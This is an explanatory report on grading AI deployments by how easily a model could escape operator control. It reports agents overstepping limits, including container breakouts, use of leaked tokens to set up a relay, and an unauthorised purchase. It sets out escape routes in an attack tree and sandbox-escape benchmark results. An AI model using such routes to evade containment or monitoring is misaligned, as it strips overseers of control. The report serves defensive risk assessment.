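# Grading AI deployments by how easily they could escape control

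## What a deployment is and what it means for one to escape

An AI deployment is a trained model together with its software, tools, permissions, infrastructure, operators and users. An escape happens when an AI acts or keeps running outside the limits its operators set. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, but the same model can be easy to contain in one deployment and hard to contain in another, because deployments give it access to different networks, accounts and machines. "Escapability" is a working term, not an established metric, for how easily a deployment would allow an escape. Computer security has methods for grading whole systems, and AI developers set thresholds for what their models can do, but no developer or regulator appears to grade AI deployments by escapability.

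### One model in two settings

Suppose a company uses one model in two places. On its website, the model has no tools and only returns text when a person types in a chat window. In the back office, the same model runs around the clock as an assistant, with an email account, a scheduler that starts it at set times, and a cloud account through which it can rent computers.

Suppose the model goes wrong in the same way in both deployments and plans to move its work to a computer that nobody at the company watches. In the chat window, the plan is only text, so a person would have to agree with it and carry it out. The assistant can itself rent the computer, send files to it and schedule a check on the job for the next morning.

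A test of the model alone would give the company the same result for both. Testers run the model in their own software, set it tasks and count the successes, so the score doesn't depend on what product the company later builds. This is deliberate, because "capability" usually means what a system can do under ideal conditions, with skilled prompting and enough resources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. It comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and misaligned goals in AI models. A capability test therefore estimates the most a system can do, and how close the system comes to that limit depends partly on what the deployment supplies. A model cannot use its skill at writing to people without email infrastructure, or allocate computers to itself without access to cloud accounts.

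What the model is capable of still matters, since a cloud account adds little danger if the model cannot write a working script. A model confined to a chat window can still act outside it if a user pastes its commands into a terminal, and Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting further access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over even to a deployment that closely resembles the test.

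### What a deployment contains

A language model computes the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and they do nothing until a computer loads them to run the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold, also called the harness, as every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. In that paper's agent, the scaffold includes the system prompt (standing text that frames the task) and the code that finds the model's requests for tools and passes them to programs that open files or run code. When a model "sends an email", it writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold calls the email program. An operator can therefore set the scaffold to refuse some requests.

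An agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it work in steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes these steps as a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and begins again. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is the ability to act on connected systems. To contain those actions, operators often run an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. The model commonly runs on other machines, so an agent can break out of its sandbox without its weights leaving those machines.

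In this report, "deployment" includes internal use as well as release to the public, which is what the word often means in industry. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) covers systems that only the developer's own staff can use, and notes that these differ from public ones in configuration, access and applications. Staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt or connect the model to other tools. The same company can therefore confine a model tightly in a public deployment and loosely in an internal one, so a single grade for the model would misdescribe at least one of the two deployments.

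### Four events that share a name

The word "escape" covers events that have little in common. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines by cause, distinguishing, for example, between an agent that exploited a flaw and a test partner's misconfigured network. Sorting by what the AI ends up doing is more useful for grading, because the operator's remedy depends on what the AI did.

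An AI **acts outside its sandbox** when it affects files, networks or machines that its operators had put off limits. The model still runs in the same place, and the operator can still cut it off. Acting outside a sandbox was the first step in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got from a test environment into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue internal deployment" for unsanctioned copies of a model running on the operator's own machines. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two possible forms: a complete instance with its own accelerator chips, or a client program with specially privileged access to the company's existing model service. The weights need not leave the operator's machines, so monitoring outgoing traffic might not detect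 the deployment. Unexplained chip use could reveal it, because the chips are valuable and many employees have reason to investigate missing capacity, but Anthropic considered this only a weak mitigating factor.

**Copying the weights elsewhere** is what researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic says the AI would have to copy the weights to an outside server, set up a scaffold there, and buy or steal enough computing power to keep running. The company judged that sustaining this undetected was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits. Even if the copy achieves nothing, the weights may be easier to steal from the outside server. To copy the weights, the AI needs access to the weights file. A customer's agent that calls a developer's model over the internet normally lacks this access, although it may be able to start more agents through the same service.

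**A system survives an attempt to switch it off** when an operator stops a process or revokes a password and the AI, or something it started, keeps running. This can happen without any resistance at the moment of shutdown, for example because of a forgotten scheduled job. Lawmakers have taken a particular interest in this event. Among the definitions Stix and colleagues collected, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to shut down a model, and a United States Senate bill refers to systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms.

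An agent can cross a sandbox boundary to finish a task, yet make no copies of itself and stop as soon as someone tells it to. A rogue copy in a data centre can run for weeks without connecting to an outside network. One event can also lead to another, as when a sandbox failure lets an agent reach a machine that holds model weights.

An escape within the developer's own systems could do more harm than one that takes the model's weights outside, so distance travelled may be a poor way to rank escapes. In an early 2026 assessment of one model, Anthropic rated the potential for major harm from self-exfiltration below that of most other routes it considered, but warned that even one successful launch of a rogue internal copy could have serious consequences. A copy that stays inside keeps its access to the developer's research and systems, which a copy on a rented server would lose. The assessment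 would apply less to a model better able to support itself outside.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues come closest to providing a vocabulary for whole deployments. They divide an AI system's circumstances into three components.

The deployment context is the use case combined with the environment. If an army uses one system to transliterate archive documents and another to help choose targets, the two share an environment, but only the targeting system is in a "high-stakes context". In such a context, a malfunction would probably do severe damage, and complexity or shortage of time makes it likely to spread before anyone can respond. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. A system may have access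 to a social media site and permission to read posts there but not to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use the permission.

The authors agree that a framework built on capabilities (what a system can do at its best) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use) would be more intuitive. They set both aside because researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each capability, and at what level each becomes dangerous. For example, researchers dispute whether an AI would need to self-replicate at all. There is also no accepted way to account for several moderate capabilities that become dangerous in combination. An operator can already list a system's tools and authorisations without resolving these questions.

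A deployment's affordances and permissions affect how easily an AI could escape, while its context mostly affects how much damage would follow. The authors note that malfunctions are not necessarily more frequent in high-stakes settings. A hospital system with no outside connections may be hard for an AI to escape from, but losing control of it could still do terrible harm.

The definition also needs to distinguish between what an AI has been told it may do and what its permissions technically allow. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. The user had not authorized the purchase, but the payment still went through. Only a limit enforced by other software can count as a barrier when the question is what the AI could do.

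The framework offers advice rather than a scale, mainly to give each system only the access its task requires. The authors expect even this restriction to become harder to maintain as businesses find it profitable to grant more access and as future systems become able to persuade people or get around the limits.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues do offer a scale for outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed each on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing further actions by the AI and by halting the process it has already begun. (In computer security "persistence" has a narrower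 meaning: continuing to run, or to influence later runs, after a reset, restart or revocation.)

The result is three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. An AI coding tool that deleted a company's database against instructions falls here.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
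- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. It accounts for the other four.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 United States government assessment of national risks. Damage of D dollars gets a score of 100 × log(D) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts that line at 62 and a loss of $550 trillion at 100. The mildest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold, so the line comes from the government's practice and not from a gap in the scenarios. Apollo Research describes the taxonomy as approximate in its summary.

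A larger problem for studying escapes is that the plot uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, because separate data were not available. It therefore can't represent an unsanctioned copy that ran unnoticed for a year and damaged nothing, which would be very persistent but hardly severe.

Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is, but they argue that society will probably face a loss of control eventually if capable systems keep gaining access. In 2025 they held that nothing that had happened so far counted as loss of control. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, also from Apollo Research, wrote in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that the first real incidents of bounded loss of control had occurred that year. Their definition of bounded loss of control still includes the difficulty of containment and the possible effect on national security but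 leaves out the dollar threshold, so classifying an incident depends more on judgement.

### Could it get out, would it try, would anyone stop it

Degrees of loss of control describe what happens after something has gone wrong. Assessing the risk beforehand means answering three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the AI could escape, given its abilities and what the deployment lets it access. The second is whether it would try, where "try" describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings or wishes. The third is whether a person or an automatic safeguard would stop it in time.

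Anthropic's treatment of self-exfiltration shows why the answers should be reported separately. The company counted Mythos Preview's apparent lack of any tendency to attempt it as a moderate mitigating factor, and counted monitoring and the security around the weights as weak ones. The overall verdict of very low risk does not show how much it rested on the model's good behaviour. That evidence is also the least durable. Anthropic cautions that alignment is sensitive to the details of training and that its findings do not simply transfer to the next model, whereas a password that grants too much access will grant the next model the same access. The company also judged Mythos Preview to be better aligned than any earlier model but riskier than all of them, because it was more capable.

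Stopping an escape depends on responding quickly as well as detecting it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Escapability is mainly about whether the AI could get out. Five parts of a deployment affect this: network access and isolation, credentials and tools, persistence, replication (starting more working copies), and dependence on people. The imagined company's two uses of its model differ on all five.

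| Part | Chat window without tools | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Network access and isolation | Returns text to one user's screen | Sends email and contacts a cloud provider |
| Credentials and tools | Holds none | Holds a mailbox login and a cloud key, with whatever those open |
| Persistence | Stops when the session ends | Starts again on schedule; rented machines keep running |
| Replication | Has no means of starting a copy | Can rent machines and, with access to a model service, start more agents on them |
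| Dependence on people | Needs a person to type each turn and act on the answer | Needs someone to keep paying the bills |

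## How computer security grades whole systems

Programmers were trying to contain untrustworthy software long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading other files, but it must still read the data it works on, and it might pass that data to whoever owns the program. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally would not. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

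### Confinement and the Orange Book

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could write the data to a file that its owner can open, or send its owner a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. More subtly, it could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from the changes in performance. This is a covert channel, a channel that nobody designed to carry information. Lampson noted that a sender can use such a channel reliably no matter how faint the effect is, although the data may move very slowly.

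Cutting the program off from all other programs would work, but Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined. The rule also applies to an AI agent's tools, since a sandbox does not confine an agent that can call an unrestricted email program outside it. Lampson also treated confinement as a constraint on a running program rather than a property of the program, so the same program can be confined on one machine and unconfined on another, like the company's model in its two deployments.

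Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that operators could close the ordinary channels with little overhead but that closing covert channels would slow a system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

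The United States Department of Defense adopted this idea in an early attempt to grade complete systems. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), better known as the Orange Book, had seven classes:

- Class D was for systems that had failed to qualify for anything higher.
- Classes C1 and C2 let users decide who could open their files. C2 also required individual log-ins and a record of what each user did.
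- Classes B1, B2 and B3 added secrecy labels and rules that users could not waive. From B2 upwards, developers also had to search for covert channels.
- Class A1 required the same functions as B3, plus a formal specification and verification of the design.

Covert channels mattered because these systems held information at several levels of secrecy, and *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, from the research institute SRI, defines them as flaws in a system's multilevel security. The Orange Book classed a channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast, and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. How well these limits would contain an AI depends on what it is sending. At one bit per second, an AI could send out a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to send a terabyte of model weights.

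The Orange Book graded security functions and confidence in them on a single scale, so a simple system with an exceptionally well-checked design could not reach a high class unless it also had the secrecy labels. The Common Criteria, a later international standard, separates the protection a product offers from how thoroughly evaluators have checked it. It is still in use, and Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe it as the foundation of the European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme.

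### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer states which threats a product should withstand and in what environment. The evaluator then looks for attacks that work and estimates the "attack potential" of each, meaning what it would demand of an attacker. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has a table of points for estimating this from five factors.

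| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months, and 2 more for each month after that, to a maximum of 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack is impossible |
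| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Information is "restricted" if the developer shares it only under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attacker needs access for less than a day, and "moderate" if they need it for less than a month. A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

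Suppose an outsider wants the cloud key that the imagined company's always-on assistant holds. The easiest attack that works takes three weeks (4 points) and requires an expert (6), design documents that the company gives only to contractors under a non-disclosure agreement (3), two weeks of access to the system (4), and an ordinary computer (0). The total is 17, so the attack requires Moderate potential. Since an attacker with Moderate potential would succeed, the evaluator can conclude only that the system resists attackers in the band below, Enhanced-Basic.

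A product that claims to resist attackers of a given strength fails if such an attacker can succeed with even one attack. The easiest attack therefore determines the grade. Evaluators also have to consider combinations of weaknesses, because one may make another easier to exploit.

Adding the points implies how much each factor counts relative to the others. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, nearly as much as needing two months instead of one day. The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is one such adaptation. The manual's own worked example is hard to reproduce because it gives a guessable numeric code 1 point and places it below Basic, although the Basic band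 starts at 0.

### When the attacker is already inside

The attacker could also be the assistant itself. No certification body appears to have published attack-potential ratings for an AI inside the system under evaluation, but each of the five factors can be reconsidered for this case.

The time scale is based on how fast people work. An agent that works around the clock, or several agents dividing up the search, might finish an expert's three weeks of work in a day. For an AI, the number of attempts a deployment allows before someone notices may be a better measure than the number of days.

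Expertise is scarce among human attackers, but every copy of an expert-level model has the same skill. The manual reserves its highest expertise rating for attacks that need expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography, and a single model may know both. This factor depends mostly on the model, and capability tests can help estimate it. It may change when the operator installs a newer model, even if the rest of the deployment stays the same.

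The assistant may already have the knowledge that an outsider would need to steal. An agent that maintains a company's software reads restricted design documents as part of its job, and one inside an AI developer might have helped write the monitoring code.

An agent also gets its access as part of its job, but the operator can limit how long that access lasts. In one of the manual's examples, an attack takes two weeks but the key changes every week, so the evaluator treats the attack as impossible instead of giving it points. Ending an agent's sessions and replacing its passwords could have the same effect, unless something the agent started survives the reset.

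Equipment is the factor most likely to favour the defender. A software agent cannot attach a probe to a chip or carry a laptop out of the building, and it starts with only the tools its deployment supplies. However, the manual counts hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, and a cloud account might provide those.

If the assistant can do the work in a day and already has the documents, the access and a computer, only the 6 points for expertise remain. An attack on the same flaw is then rated Basic instead of Moderate, and a system open to a Basic attack fails even the lowest level of Common Criteria vulnerability testing. A certificate based on the outsider's 17 points would therefore be a poor guide to whether the deployment could contain its own AI.

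The manual treats motivation as part of attack potential, but the table assigns no points for it. Except at the extremes, evaluators find it hard to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation. This supports assessing whether an AI would try to escape separately from whether it could.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

To grade a deployment by its easiest attack, someone has to find that attack. Security engineers begin with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack or misbehave, by what route and for what purpose. They can set out the routes in an attack tree, a method Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the root, and each branch is a way to reach it. Some branches consist of several steps that must all succeed.

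Here is a small tree for the assistant, with invented estimates of the hours of skilled work required. The goal is to run a program on a machine the company does not watch, and any one of the three routes is enough.

- Rent a machine: use the cloud key (1 hour) and get past the spending check (30 hours). Total: 31 hours.
- Enlist an employee: find a suitable person (5 hours) and persuade them (60 hours). Total: 65 hours.
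- Break out of the sandbox: find a flaw in it (200 hours) and reach another machine (40 hours). Total: 240 hours.

When several steps must all succeed, their hours add up, and the attacker can choose the quickest route, so reaching the goal takes 31 hours. If the company strengthens the sandbox until breaking out takes 1,000 hours, reaching the goal still takes 31. If it removes the cloud key and leaves the assistant no other way to rent a machine, the total rises to 65 hours, and the employees become the weakest point.

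Analysts can also put probabilities on the steps, but these are harder to combine. If two steps each succeed half the time, both will succeed a quarter of the time only if they are independent. If both depend on the same skill, a model that manages one will probably manage the other, and the combined chance could be close to a half. A tree also omits any route its makers did not think of.

Attack trees become unwieldy when many routes share steps. An attack graph represents each situation an attacker could be in, such as controlling a particular machine with a particular password, and links it to the situations the attacker could reach next. Sheyner and colleagues showed in 2002 that software could generate these graphs from a description of a network and its flaws. The software can then search for the shortest path to something valuable.

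*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) draws a graph of this type for AI agents. In one path, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the model reads it and issues a command, and a tool runs the command, which changes a system file. Each link shows the technique and what it requires, so a defender can see where a check would break the path. One of the paper's proposed security metrics, "Privilege Escalation Distance," is close to a measure of what an agent can reach with its tools and credentials.

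The five types of attacker in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's threat model are all people or services that manipulate the agent or the parts it depends on, and do not include the model itself. They place the model's weights in the "trusted computing base", the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system, although they treat the model's output as untrusted. To assess escapability, an analyst would have to start the graph from the model, with every tool and password it already has, and count only the safeguards that still work if the model misbehaves.

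### CVSS and OWASP's score for agents

Many steps in a tree or graph depend on a particular software flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit (for example, whether an attacker can do it over the internet and what privileges they need) and how much harm would follow in the vulnerable system and others. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes this score as a worst case that is not specific to any particular system. Users can adjust it for their own security controls and the importance of the affected system, but the adjusted score still covers only one flaw.

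OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed a way to include the deployment. Its scoring system for agentic AI, AIVSS, starts with the CVSS score of a flaw and increases it according to ten characteristics of the agent:

- autonomy, meaning whether it can act without a person's approval
- the breadth and power of its tools
- how far natural language controls what it does
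- its use of information about its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to change identity or role
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

Each characteristic scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The formula then fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

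increase = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. A final step multiplies the total by a number between 0.67 and 1, depending on the strength of the safeguards, so even the best safeguards can reduce the score only by a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional.

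A rough application of OWASP's rubric gives the imagined company's chat window 2 points out of 10 and its assistant 6.5. If both have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective safeguards, the chat window scores 6.0, which is Medium, and the assistant 8.2, which is High. The formula can therefore separate two deployments of the same model, which a test of the model alone cannot do. However, the difference nearly disappears for severe flaws, and with a CVSS score of 9.4 the results would be 9.5 and 9.8.

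AIVSS is also unsuited to measuring escapability on its own, because it scores only flaws that someone has already found. An assistant that rents a computer with a key it was given may not need a flaw to escape. None of the ten characteristics measures whether an agent could start copies of itself, or how long it could run without people.

A more general objection to formulas of this kind is that they do arithmetic on ranks. OWASP's rubric ranks "full" above "partial" and "partial" above "none", but doesn't establish by how much. An agent with five full characteristics and five absent scores 5, and so does an agent with all ten partial. If "partial" were worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, the second agent would score 4 and look safer than the first. At 0.6, it would score 6 and look more dangerous, even though neither agent had changed.

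OWASP partly acknowledges this problem by telling users not to average its scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But this advice covers only the final score, which the formula has already produced by adding up ranks.

CVSS has faced the same criticism for years. In a mailing-list post titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Aitel (2019) publicised a paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that objected to putting qualitative judgements on a number line. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that the institute's researchers also complained that too many organisations use base scores to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* adds that the scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. People also apply the system inconsistently.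 When researchers asked 59 evaluators to rate the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings.

The best defence of the formula comes from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022), which compared the version 3 equation's scores with the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. It found that the scores differed from that opinion by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The equation therefore reproduces the maintainers' judgement quite closely, but the comparison does not test whether their judgement predicts attacks.

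CVSS version 4 relies less on arithmetic. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, then used experts' comparisons of the sets to order them from least to most severe. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, drops the numbers altogether in its *CVSS v4* and looks up the severity band in a table. Anyone who combines the parts of an AI deployment into one grade faces the same choice between a formula and a table.

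### Grades defined by a threat

A grade can also state directly what a system must withstand. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels for protecting weights against theft. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop a particular class of attacker:

- SL1: amateurs, comparable to one person with several days and up to $1,000
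- SL2: professionals attacking opportunistically, comparable to one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, with the syndicates comparable to ten experts with several months and up to $1 million
- SL4: standard operations by leading state cyber agencies, comparable to 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion

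Because each level specifies an attacker, its meaning stays the same when the technology changes. A company can also test whether its system meets the lower levels by giving hired attackers the stated time and budget. Nobody is likely to spend $1 billion on a test, so a claim to have reached SL5 must rest largely on expert judgement.

Biosafety levels address a threat that starts inside the laboratory. United States guidance defines four levels. BSL-1 is for organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults, and BSL-2 is for moderate hazards that do not usually spread through the air. BSL-3 is for organisms that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections, and BSL-4 is for those that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease with no known treatment. Each level specifies working practices, safety equipment and building features. The level depends on the work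 as well as the organism, so a procedure that creates a fine spray may require stricter containment than routine handling of the same sample. Where data are lacking, the guidance favours precautions that may prove stronger than necessary.

An escapability grade would need to draw on both scales. As in a laboratory, the hazard is inside and operators are trying to keep it there. Unlike a virus, however, a capable AI might study the safety procedures and look for weaknesses, so the definition would have to include the AI's abilities, as RAND's levels include the attackers'. But RAND's reference attackers are all people, and their budgets and working time do not translate easily to an AI.

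### Whether anyone can show that a system is secure

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) raises a problem for all of these grades. It argues that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because security concerns the future and a system with no known flaws may have undiscovered ones. One escape therefore proves that an AI deployment is escapable, but a year without an escape does not prove that it is inescapable.

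Herley concludes from this asymmetry that new attacks can justify adding safeguards, but no evidence can justify removing one. An attack that succeeds despite a safeguard refutes the claim that the safeguard is sufficient for security. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require finding a secure system that lacks it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. His examples are the standard password rules, for which he could find no evidence of better outcomes. He had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident.

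When Schneier (2016) linked to Herley's paper on his blog, a reader replied that security is a matter of degree and that systems can still be compared. Herley had already considered this objection. If two groups of users have the same outcomes with and without a safeguard, its defenders can still say that it improves security. The safeguard may be a backup that matters only if the main defence fails, like the lifeboats on a ship that never sinks, or the attack may be too rare to show up in the figures. In his view, a comparison becomes testable only when someone states the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference.

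Attack potential and RAND's levels come close to meeting that requirement because they specify the attacker. Unlike "this deployment is secure", the claim "an agent with these tools, instructed to escape, will not do so within 100 hours" can be tested, because one escape in that time would refute it. Claims like this also allow systems to be ranked by the resources that the least demanding known attack requires. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) defends a similar approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do.

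Such a ranking is only as reliable as the search for attacks it is based on. If testers spend a year on one deployment and an afternoon on another, the second may look stronger only because they have not found its weaknesses. A grade based on known attacks therefore needs to come with a record of who searched, with what model and for how long, and the operator has to lower it when someone finds an easier way to escape.

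## Network access and sandbox isolation

The imagined company's chat window and its always-on assistant differ first in what they can connect to. An AI that can send data out of its sandbox can copy files elsewhere or take over other machines, so most escape routes need a network connection at some point. Operators often say that a deployment has "no internet access", or something similar. In several incidents in 2026, operators had intended this, but the agents' actual access was much wider.

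### From no network to the open internet

OpenAI's research environment allowed different amounts of egress (outbound network traffic) for different work, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Each agent ran in a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system). OpenAI meant some containers to have no internet access. Some could install software from a package mirror, an internal service that downloads public software and keeps copies. Some could read web pages through a cache that applied central rules. With unrestricted access as the top level, these arrangements form an illustrative four-level scale, though no standard appears to define such levels for AI agents.

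| Level | What the agent can reach | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its own sandbox | No service within reach passes traffic on |
| Package mirror | Software that an internal service stores or fetches | The mirror sends out nothing except genuine software requests |
| Filtered web | Pages that a proxy or cache fetches | The filter stops every request that sends data out or changes something |
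| Open internet | Any public address | The security of other people's systems and the model's own restraint |

At the two middle levels, the agent's container has no internet connection, but the agent can contact a service that does. If the agent can influence what that service sends and read what comes back, it can communicate indirectly with the outside world. Lampson's rule about the programs that a confined program calls also applies to such a service.

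OpenAI's web cache shows how a deployment at a middle level can reach a higher one. In May 2026, agents that had been given the cache to read the web found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Working through the cache, they used the tokens to create a repository on the site, and one agent then set up a small relay program there. A deployment should therefore be graded by the best-connected service its agent can influence, unless someone has tested the limits on that service.

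### Separate limits on tools, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a set of plug-ins called the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes them as purpose-built for evaluating agents safely. The toolkit treats three kinds of isolation separately. Tool isolation limits which actions a model can request. Host isolation separates the programs the model executes from the rest of the machine, and network isolation limits which other machines those programs can contact.

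Host isolation and network controls can each hold without the other. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection but strong host isolation, using virtual machines, which imitate complete computers with their own kernels and are usually harder to break out of than containers. In the same month, an agent at OpenAI broke out of its container and took control of the virtual machine around it, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. The word "sandboxed" accurately describes both set-ups, so a grader would learn very little about either from it.

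Weakness in one kind of isolation can undermine another. An agent with internet access can look up weaknesses in its host, and an agent that controls its host may gain the host's network connections. In one incident, agents at OpenAI obtained a published exploit for a recent kernel flaw, adapted it and used it to escape a container.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measures

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested host isolation by instructing models to break it. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, puts a container inside a virtual machine and hides a short string in a file on the virtual machine. The model succeeds if it submits exactly that string, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. The model can succeed without leaving the virtual machine, so the test can measure real breakouts without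 endangering other systems.

The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell it to get out but not which weakness they have left for it. Nobody monitors the attempt, so the model does not have to be stealthy.

Each of the 18 tasks contains one known type of weakness. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the software and settings that run an individual container, and six the kernel. The researchers rated difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional experienced in such escapes would need. Level 1 covers obvious configuration mistakes that take under ten minutes to exploit, and level 5 covers kernel flaws and similarly complex problems that take one to two hours.

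In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The large models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5.

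Some of these scores reflect willingness as well as skill. GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model could not break out if it kept trying.

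Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an agent or an attacker could afford a lot of them. If a model had an independent 40% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. But repetition would add little if the 40% were an average across tasks the model nearly always solves and tasks it never solves.

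Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks, but this kind of hint helped GPT-5 little once its budget was large. Agents that can exchange notes may help each other in the same way.

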